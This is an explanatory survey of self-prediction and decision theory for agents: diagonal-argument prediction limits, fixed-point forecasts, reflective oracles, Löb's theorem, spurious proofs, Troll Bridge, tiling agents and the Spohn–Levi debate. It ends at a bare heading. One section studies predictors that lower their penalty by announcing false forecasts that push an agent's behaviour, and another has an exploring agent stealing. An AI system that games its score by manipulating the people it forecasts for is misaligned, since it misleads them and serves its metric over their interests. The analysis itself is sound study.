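Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn the diagonal argument into a design for a laboratory experiment. For any predictor that always answers by a stated deadline, they construct an experiment whose controller has a full description of the experiment. The controller runs the predictor on this description and produces the opposite result. In the optical version, a single photon passes through an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it. Setting the phase on one path to 0 or π determines which of two detectors will click, and the controller chooses the phase that sends the photon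 to the detector that wasn't predicted. The photon's path has to be long enough for the controller to finish before the photon arrives.

The experiment is a proposal, and the underlying argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. The proposal's main contribution is to work out the time and equipment needed. Wani and colleagues also note that a predictor can't avoid failure by choosing its answer at random, because the controller waits for the answer and reverses it. They stress that this failure is a worst case, and that the predictor may do very well on ordinary experiments.

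Their remedy is to keep the experiment's own description from influencing any control that can affect the result in the same run. The controller may still respond to sensors and save an analysis of itself for later runs. Current quantum error-correction systems already satisfy this condition. The remedy would hamper a planning agent, since the agent makes forecasts of itself in order to act on them.

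In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) claims that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions stay accurate. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), so it reaches a tolerance δ no later than T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε). With λ = 1 per day, C = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 11.5 days, and an agent that knows these values can easily calculate it. Ganguly argues that finding the exact horizon in every case is as hard as the halting problem, but only sketches the argument and never shows how being able to find the horizon would let an agent solve the halting problem. The claim may be true for some broad class of agents and environments, but it remains unproved.

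In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, Altman (2026) claims to prove by a diagonal argument that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Altman assumes that every machine on a numbered list finishes on each of its finitely many inputs, but the proof also relies on the recursion theorem, which needs a list that includes programs that never finish. If every machine did finish, one could predict each of them by running it on all its inputs, which would give the predictor that the paper's impossibility theorem rules out.

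### Predictions that survive being announced

A predictor has more room if it can announce a probability. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to go for a run, and its chance of going depends on the announced chance p:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

Suppose an agent is told the probability p that it will go for a run, and then goes with probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. It goes 90% of the time if it hears that it certainly won't, and 30% of the time if it hears that it certainly will. A prediction that stays true after the agent has learned it and reacted to it is called a fixed point, and it must satisfy f(p) = p. Solving 0.9 − 0.6p = p gives p = 0.5625, so if the predictor announces a 56.25% chance, the agent goes for a run 56.25% of the time.

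The predictor can find this number by repeatedly adjusting its forecast for the effect of the last one. If it first announces 0, the agent's real chance is 0.9. Announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.36, announcing 0.36 raises it to 0.684, and the next values are about 0.490 and 0.606. Each value is 40% closer to 0.5625 than the one before, so MacKay's chain of corrections is still endless, but it converges to 0.5625.

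A fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that the agent's chance of acting doesn't jump as p changes. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Since f(p) − p is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, which means f(p) = p.

Repeatedly correcting the prediction doesn't always find this point. Suppose an agent always runs if p is below 0.4 and never runs if p is above 0.6, and its chance of running falls linearly from 1 to 0 between those values. The fixed point is 0.5, but a predictor that starts at 0 and keeps correcting itself will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. It can still find the fixed point by narrowing the interval in which f(p) − p changes sign.

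A strict contrarian has no fixed point. If it always runs when the announced probability p is below ½ and never runs otherwise, its chance of running is always 1 or 0 and never equals p. If it instead tosses a fair coin when p is exactly ½, then ½ is a fixed point. Announcing ½ is then correct, but no one can tell from it whether the agent will run today.

An agent that tends to conform may have several fixed points. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, the predictions 0, ½ and 1 all come true. The agent gives up if it hears that it will certainly give up, and carries on if it hears that it will certainly carry on. Both forecasts are accurate, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone. If the forecast comes from the agent's self-model, what the agent expects of itself partly determines what it does.

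### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the idea of the coin toss to programs that ask questions about themselves. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and it may answer questions no program could settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some threshold r. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above r and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly r, it may answer at random.

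A program can query an oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.7, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the answer were always yes and would always output 1 if it were always no. But if the oracle answers no 70% of the time and yes 30% of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.7, and the rules allow a random answer when the probability equals the threshold. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one set of answer probabilities can satisfy the rules for all programs and thresholds at once.

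Random answers help here because the oracle only has to be right about the probability that the program outputs 1. In the experiment that Wani and colleagues propose, the predictor has to be right about the result of a single run, and the controller can reverse any answer the predictor gives.

Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to define agents that treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment. Attempts to do this with ordinary programs fail because of diagonal arguments. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's move with certainty, one of them would always want to change. If each expects the other to show heads half the time, neither gains by changing, so the predictions are stable.

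No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. Some of these oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer probabilities, but it can't in general tell how close they are. Others aren't even limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* acknowledges that it is also hard to justify assuming that all players consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless build on reflective oracles to obtain learning agents that predict one another consistently.

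### Predictors rewarded for accuracy

Even when a fixed point exists, a predictor may have a reason not to announce it. Forecasters are often scored by a quadratic penalty, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the real chance of the event is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the real chance. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and is largest when q = ½. A weather forecaster can't change q, so the best forecast is p = q. But if the agent hears the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the predictor can also lower its penalty by making the agent's behaviour less uncertain.

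With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the average penalty is 2.2p² − 2.4p + 0.9, which is lowest at p ≈ 0.545, where the agent's real chance of running is about 0.573. The predictor does slightly better with this false forecast than with the true one of 0.5625, because lowering the forecast slightly from the fixed point adds very little inaccuracy and makes the agent's choice a little more certain.

The difference is much larger for an agent that responds to encouragement. Suppose that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p:

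| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.667 (fixed point) | 0.667 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The fixed point is the only accurate forecast, but it has a higher penalty than either extreme. A predictor that minimises its penalty will announce that the agent is certain to run. This announcement raises the agent's chance of running from 67% to 90%, and overstates the new chance by 10 percentage points. The predictor would have the same incentive if running were bad for the agent, since the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent gains or loses.

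A designer could instead train the predictor to match the frequency observed after its previous announcement, without rewarding it for changing that frequency. In both examples, this leads step by step to the fixed point. But the method needs many similar decisions, and the predictions can swing back and forth if the agent reacts too strongly. The problem can also arise inside a single agent. If an agent rewards its self-model for accuracy and acts on the self-model's forecasts, the self-model can improve its score by making the agent more predictable, whether or not the agent's choices improve.

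## What an agent can prove about its own actions

An agent that has its own source code can try to prove what the code will do. A valid proof from true assumptions never has a false conclusion, so proofs seem safer than a compressed self-model. But an agent that bases its choices on such proofs can take five dollars when it could have had ten, even though everything it has proved is true.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

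A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. A statement is provable if some proof ends with it. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Because any text can be coded as a number, "this text is a proof of P" can be turned into a statement about numbers. Peano arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for "P is provable".

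Anyone who trusts a system will accept □P → P, meaning that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, restricts when the system can prove this about itself. If it can prove □P → P, it can also prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in number theory. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, the system would then be able to prove a falsehood. A system that proves only truths can therefore prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

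The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, much as a quine does. ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". The system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to ψ.
2. The system can check a proof of ψ, so "ψ is provable" is also provable. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if ψ is provable, then P is true.
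4. Step 3 is ψ itself, so the system has now proved ψ. It can therefore prove that ψ is provable, and by step 3 it can prove P.

Gödel's result about consistency follows if P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that the system never proves 0 = 1. If the system could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Five dollars or ten

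Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to analyse an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it gets. The world is a simple program that sets U equal to A. The agent knows the code of both programs and does the following:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
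2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

Since the 10 is worth more, we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0":

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find in time.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the 5.
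3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. In this kind of logic, an "if–then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since A = 10 is false, the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true.

This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's formal system can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length and the agent's search is limited, but Critch's version of the theorem, described below, covers limited searches.

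Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and P is true, but the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the world's code. This would conflict with the second half of P only if the agent took the 10.

The agent is physically able to take the 10, and the same machine could run a program that takes it. The agent's mistake is to judge an option by a sentence that is true only because the agent rejects that option. A compressed self-model isn't the cause, since the agent knows the world's code and its own exactly. More thought doesn't help because the proof remains valid, and experience doesn't help because the agent never finds out what taking the 10 would bring.

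A similar problem affects agents that use probabilities. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, this calculation gives 0/0.

People choose the 10 without difficulty. Someone who is sure of taking it might think they would take the 5 only if they were blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this strange prediction does no harm because the person still takes the 10. The formal agent makes an equally strange prediction, but about the 10.

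### Attempts at repair

#### Shorter proofs

An agent could start with the shortest proofs and act on the first one that gives a value for both bills. In the simple world above, it would take the 10, because there is a short proof that each bill pays its face value. But suppose the world's program needs a long calculation to reach the same payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a spurious proof can stay short by skipping the calculation, so the agent may find it first. A strict limit on proof length might then exclude the useful proof and leave the spurious one.

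#### Acting against the proof

Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof would conclude that taking the $10 bill yields 0, while the world's code implies that taking it yields 10. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, but the rule would then make the agent take it, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the proof system proves only truths, no such spurious proof exists, and the agent can learn the real value of each bill. The rule works like the contrarian in a diagonal argument and prevents the agent from proving in advance what it will do.

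In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant notes a gap in this repair. A prover with limited resources may not draw every conclusion from what it has proved. For example, it might prove "I take the 5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "I take the 5". The chicken rule would not apply then, and the agent could still act on a spurious proof.

Garrabrant also considers an agent that ignores proofs about its own choice. Suppose it has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose different bills. The agent may be able to prove that its twin takes the 5, which implies that taking the 10 would get it nothing. It can also prove that the twin always makes the same choice it does, which implies that taking the 10 would get it 10. If the agent takes the 5 whenever its proofs conflict, so does the twin, and the first proof is correct. A proof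 about the twin can therefore mislead the agent even though it ignores proofs about itself.

#### Forced exploration

Another suggestion is that an agent can never be fully certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. But this uncertainty can also lead to bad predictions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to end badly, because it assumes its circuits would be damaged if it did.

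With forced exploration, the agent instead takes a random action with a small probability ε. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it will sometimes take the 10 and see that it pays 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploration can lead an agent to take irreversible actions, such as shutting itself down, or to draw the wrong conclusions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of random theft but would reject an applicant that stole whenever it could. If the agent steals during exploration and profits, it may conclude that stealing is a good policy, although the interviewer would not have hired an agent with that policy.

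#### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so an agent that knew its own code would also know what it would do. No computable set of probabilities can meet this standard for all of arithmetic. If an agent starts with flawed probabilities and adjusts them after each new proof, they may swing back and forth without settling.

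Logical induction replaces this standard with a weaker one. It treats probabilities as prices for bets on statements and requires that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. An agent might assign a probability of 10% to a distant digit of π being 7 until it has time to calculate the digit, and it can be uncertain about its own choice in the same way. If the agent also explores, this uncertainty lets it compare the two bills without dividing by zero.

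### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, an online post about a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat, shows how these repairs can fail. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays off. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In one version, the agent assigns probability 1 to everything it can prove and follows these rules:

1. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses.
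2. If it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it stays off.
3. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff and stays off if they are equal.

The first two rules are a form of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1, which never happens if the agent's logic is consistent. Crossing under rule 3 would therefore be safe, but the agent never crosses. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

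1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of Q, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off. It can't have crossed because of rule 3.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of rule 1, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent is then certain that crossing would be disastrous, so it does not cross. The size of the loss makes no difference. Even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, which would make crossing worthwhile for any chance of safety above about one in ten million, the agent would still refuse because it assigns safety a probability of zero.

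Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. The same argument shows that an agent that has proved Q can cross only because of exploration or rule 1, and both lead to an explosion. The agent's experience will also support Q, because every exploratory crossing causes an explosion. An agent that uses logical induction may cross safely many times and earn 10 each time, but it stops once it finds the proof. The post states this last result without proof.

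Eisenstat originally devised the problem as a counterexample to a more refined way of using proof length to decide which predictions about an action to trust.

One objection is that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent, such as staying off the bridge when the payoffs are equal. According to the post, the troll's rule can change to match. If the agent crosses in that case instead, the troll can count that as a dumb reason too.

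Another objection is that staying off the bridge may be reasonable. This is convincing for an agent that acts only on proof, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, which the agent can't prove. But an agent that weighs probabilities should be able to take a small risk, and it has no good reason to be certain that the bridge will explode.

The post compares the error to avoiding a chess move because only a poor player would make it, when the move looks poor only because the player avoids it. The chess program's doubts about sacrificing its rook are different, because the program already knows that it errs on one move in ten and should allow for later mistakes. But it should not reject the sacrifice by treating it as evidence that it will play worse than usual.

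Situations like Troll Bridge are probably rare, and according to the post, the problem may be too hard. But designers still face a difficult choice, because removing the chicken rule brings back spurious proofs, which the post describes as much more common than problems with trolls.

### Trusting a later self

Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans a route but relies on their later self to handle each turn of the wheel. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent expects its later self to choose well without knowing what it will choose. Standard probability theory rules this out because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knew that its later self would make the best choice, it would also know what that choice was.

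Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found in 2013 that Löb's theorem makes this trust difficult for agents that act only on proof. In their model, as Hibbard summarises it, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent doesn't want to examine every future decision in advance, so it tries to prove a general statement about any action b:

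If the successor proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.

If both agents use the same formal system, this statement has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove it for every b could also prove that every b achieves the goal, even actions that would ruin the goal. An agent whose system proves only true statements therefore can't prove the statement for every b.

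The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose system 1 is Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. System 2 adds the same kind of axiom about system 1, and system 3 adds one about system 2. An agent using system 3 can approve a successor using system 2, which can approve one using system 1. Each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle also affects an agent that builds no successor but wants to prove that it can rely on its own later reasoning.

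An agent that trusts its later self without proof can run into the procrastination paradox. Suppose it has to press a button once, at any time. Today it decides it can wait because its later self will press the button, and tomorrow it reasons the same way. Unlike the naive planner, who eventually reached the last Saturday for writing the report, this agent has no deadline and may never press the button.

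Researchers are looking for agents that can safely approve similar successors. They call these "tiling agents" because each agent can create another in a repeating pattern, as LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for further research, reports a limited result for agents that use logical induction.

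One theorem about tiling assumes that the agent knows exactly which choice its later self would find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an informal research note, relaxes this assumption. If the agent's error about that choice loses the agent at most ε in value, no change to itself looks more than ε better than staying unchanged. The error doesn't grow through the argument, but it has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the note doesn't show that it will.

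### Do finite agents escape?

Hibbard argues that real agents can avoid the Löbian obstacle because they live in a finite universe. Peano arithmetic describes infinitely many numbers, and Gödel's proofs depend on this. By Lloyd's estimate, which Hibbard uses, the universe can have at most about 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ states over the next trillion years, so an agent needs only a theory of finitely many things.

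In such a theory, one can settle any statement by checking every case. For example, in a number system with only 0, 1 and 2, where counting returns to 0 after 2, checking all three values shows that x + x + x = 0 for every x. The same method works for larger finite systems, so every statement is either true or false and no contradiction can arise. Hibbard also points out that a finite theory can't express its own consistency in Gödel's way, because that requires a statement about all possible proofs and the theory has numbers for only some of them.

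Hibbard acknowledges that an agent may lack the resources to check every case. It might then have to search for proofs and fail to find some, but he regards this as a different problem from Gödel's.

#### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch shows that a version of Löb's theorem still applies when proofs have limited length. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows with k. If the system can prove, for every k, that

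□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which it can prove p(k) for every k. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough. Critch argues that for practical proof-checking systems, it only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k. This is because a system can describe a very large limit in a short text. For example, the number 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 binary digits to write, so a proof can refer to a search of that length and still be far shorter than the limit.

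Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise, it defects.

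When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate, so Critch's theorem guarantees such a proof for every k above the threshold. We might instead expect both searches to fail, because each seems to depend on the other's result. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

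The same reasoning that shows FairBot cooperates also shows that the five-and-ten agent takes the worse bill. The agent searches all proofs of up to k characters, and if one of them proves P, it takes the 5, which makes P true. So when k is above some threshold, the agent finds such a proof and takes the 5.

#### How far Hibbard's reply reaches

Limiting an agent's memory and running time therefore doesn't by itself prevent these errors. Consistency doesn't either, since the five-and-ten agent makes its mistake without proving anything false. But Critch's theorem doesn't fully refute Hibbard, because it assumes a system that can reason about infinitely many numbers and so doesn't show that the same loop arises in the finite theories Hibbard recommends. The theorem also gives no value for the threshold, so an agent with a short search might never reach it.

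Hibbard's reply is less successful as an account of trust. A designer can use ordinary mathematics to show that a finite theory is consistent, then build an agent that relies on it. But as Hibbard explains, the agent can't state this general result within the finite theory. To establish it case by case, the agent would have to check an enormous number of possible proofs. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10³⁴ texts of just 20 characters. An agent that demands proof before trusting its successor would therefore still lack that proof.

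Hibbard also doubts that agents should rely on proof. Any proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely different observations are and whether the agent's memory is reliable, so its conclusion can't be completely certain. He favours agents that learn from statistics and estimate their chance of failure. An agent that never reasons about its own code would avoid spurious proofs. It could cross the troll's bridge if its initial estimate of the value of crossing were high enough, but if that estimate were low, its exploratory crossings would only confirm that estimate.

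## Whether a deliberating agent should predict its own choices

Forced exploration keeps an agent from being certain which of the two bills it will take. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi go further and argue that an agent should assign no probability at all to the acts it is deciding between. Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

The claim covers only the choice the agent is making now. Levi accepts that an agent can predict its later choices, just as it can predict other people's. The chess program may therefore estimate how likely it is to find the ten exact moves, but not how likely it is to sacrifice the rook now.

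### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi start from the idea that probabilities guide action, so a person's probabilities should show in the bets they are willing to make. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and theorists often take this rate to be the person's probability of rain.

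Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument that nobody has a fixed betting rate for an act they are deciding on. Suppose a commuter is choosing between the bus and the train, and the bus is worth 4 more to them. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if they take the train brings a net gain of 5, so they should buy it and take the train. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 brings a net gain of only 2, so they should refuse it and take the bus. The ratio of price to prize is 2/3 in both cases, so someone betting on the weather would accept both bets or refuse both, but the commuter's decision depends only on whether the net gain exceeds 4.

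Rabinowicz replies that the commuter should buy the first bet only if they are confident they will then take the train. Spohn's argument assumes that the commuter is certain they will choose rationally, which is a prediction of their own choice.

Levi treats choosing an act and betting on it as a single choice. Suppose act A is worth 10 and act B is worth 6, and the agent can buy a bet that pays 5 if it does A. The agent should be willing to pay up to 5 for the bet, because it can do A and get the money back. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1. If this rate is its probability, the agent is certain that it will do A. Levi also holds that an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so B is no longer an option. The same would happen in every decision, so only the best acts would be available and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi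 avoids this result by denying that agents should have probabilities for their options.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do A and buy the bet, but not to buy the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if they might not change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that his agent controls both actions, so it has no reason to doubt that it will do A after buying the bet. In his view, only someone who isn't deciding whether to do A can consider the bet by itself.

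Levi seems right about the bet he describes, but a betting rate of 1 in that bet shows only that the agent can make sure of winning, not that it was certain of its choice before anyone offered the bet. Rabinowicz concludes that betting rates don't measure probabilities when the offer of a bet can change the act.

Rabinowicz suggests a different arrangement that could measure an agent's probabilities for its own choices. The agent agrees to trade a bet at a set price C without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose the bet pays 10 if the agent does A, and the agent thinks it will do A with probability 0.3. Buying then has an expected value of 3 − C, and selling has an expected value of C − 3. An agent that guards against the worst case will agree only if C is exactly 3, and the agreement gives it no extra reason to do A or avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely so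 completely uncertain about which side they will have to take.

### Whether the probabilities have a use

Levi concedes that an agent can have probabilities for its options without contradicting itself, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn likewise argues that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White gives the example of someone deciding whether to get up. If they took their high chance of staying in bed as a reason to get up, being persuaded would lower that chance and remove the reason.

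The decision theorist James Joyce agrees that such reasoning is fallacious but sees no need to ban the probabilities. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, quotes his reply. The expected value of an act A is

Exp(A) = Σ P(S‖A) u(A, S),

where the sum runs over states of the world S, P(S‖A) is the probability of S on the assumption that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in that state. The agent's probability of doing A doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't become a reason for or against A.

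Askell points out that some agents have a good reason to consider predictions of their own acts, such as Bob, who enjoys defying them. Because of such agents, Askell defends the narrower claim that deliberation limits prediction, meaning that nobody can *always* predict a free agent, even with full information. Askell notes a possible exception. If Bob can't help forming an accurate forecast after he decides but before he acts, he can't defy that forecast.

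Doing without these probabilities also has a cost. Suppose someone thinks they have an 80% chance of getting wet if they walk and a 10% chance if they take the bus, and puts their overall chance of getting wet at 45%. The rules of probability then imply that their chance of walking is

(0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5.

Someone who mustn't assign a probability to walking therefore mustn't assign one to getting wet, or to anything else that depends on the choice in this way. Rabinowicz points out that they would also have to give up a forecast they had made earlier on good evidence, even though they still remember the evidence. He adds that the forecast can save effort, because an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely deserves little thought.

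In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for the Spohn–Levi thesis. According to Vavova, he thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has only bad arguments in its favour.

Spohn and Levi are still right that a forecast can't replace a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes neuroscientists who control a volunteer's thoughts and behaviour through a brain chip. When they say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer believes them and predicts the walk, but hasn't decided to take it. A decision also gives people a view of their future, but they base that view on their reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

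### Death in Damascus

In some decisions, the value of each option depends on how likely the agent is to choose it. In an example Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already chosen a city by predicting where he will be. Suppose this prediction is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, and count survival as 1 and death as 0.

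Let p be the man's probability of going to Aleppo. The probability that Death is waiting there is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Causal decision theory values an act by what it brings about. Since the man can't change where Death has gone, staying in Damascus is worth 0.1 + 0.8p and going to Aleppo is worth 0.9 − 0.8p:

| Chance that he goes to Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
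| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the Death in Damascus case, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and he believes that Death has reliably predicted his choice and will be waiting in the city he chooses. As he inclines towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, so the other city looks better. Rabinowicz uses the case to show that probabilities for one's own acts can explain why some deliberation is unstable.

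His deliberation has a fixed point at p = 0.5, the only value that gives him no reason to change his mind. But then the two cities look equally good, so he can't choose by comparing them. As soon as he settles on Aleppo, p rises and Damascus looks better again. If he had a coin that Death couldn't predict, he could toss it and have an even chance of surviving.

Evidential decision theory values an act by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had performed that act. Each city is then worth 0.1 whatever p is, so the man has no reason to keep changing his mind. Whether he needs to predict his own choice therefore depends on how he values his acts. Joyce's formula doesn't contain p, but on the causal reading the chance that Death is in Aleppo depends on p. If Spohn and Levi are right, the man can't assign a probability to Death's location either. He would then avoid repeatedly changing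 his mind, but he would have no expected values to compare.

### What an agent is choosing between

The man in Damascus takes for granted that he can reach Aleppo if he chooses to. An agent may be less sure of its abilities. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers a robot that can send its motors a command to move left but may slip on the floor. Suppose moving left is worth 10, slipping is worth −5 and waiting is worth 8, and the command works 80% of the time. If "move left" counts as an option, its value is 10, because the robot doesn't move left in the cases where it slips. But all the robot can do is send the command, which is worth

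0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7,

so it should wait.

An agent can avoid the mistake by treating its options as decisions. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, proposes that an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make. Any doubt about whether a decision will succeed is then a doubt about its consequences, which the agent can include when it calculates the decision's expected value.

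Schwarz questions whether agents have the certainty this requires. People may doubt that they have the willpower to make a decision, or be unsure exactly what they have decided. He also discusses Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who can hold a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. The marksman controls which way he holds it but couldn't describe it as a set of joint angles, and the description "decide to shoot at the target" fits all of the ways equally.

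Schwarz's solution is to give each control state, such as a motor command, its own label in the agent's probability model. The label doesn't describe the command. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow each label under different conditions. A robot might find that one command moves it left 95% of the time on a dry floor and 50% of the time on a slippery one. When it chooses the command, it becomes certain only of the label, and it can still doubt that it will move left.

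A harder case is an agent that may be unable to make the decision at all. In Mullen's example, Brenda is considering whether to ford a creek, but a demon might strike her down just as she is about to decide to do it. Suppose crossing is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and being struck down is worth −100, and the risk is 10%. If Brenda decides to ford the creek, the demon hasn't stopped her, so the decision looks as if it is worth 10. But if she allows for the demon, heading for that decision is worth

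0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

and she should stay where she is. Mullen proposes that her option is a conditional, "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This can be true even if the demon strikes, so it leaves room for her doubt.

Schwarz instead restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, and admits that this may exclude agents who merely suspect interference. For ordinary doubts, though, his account suits a bounded agent better, because the agent can learn what it is able to do without an accurate description of how it works.

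### Professor Procrastinate

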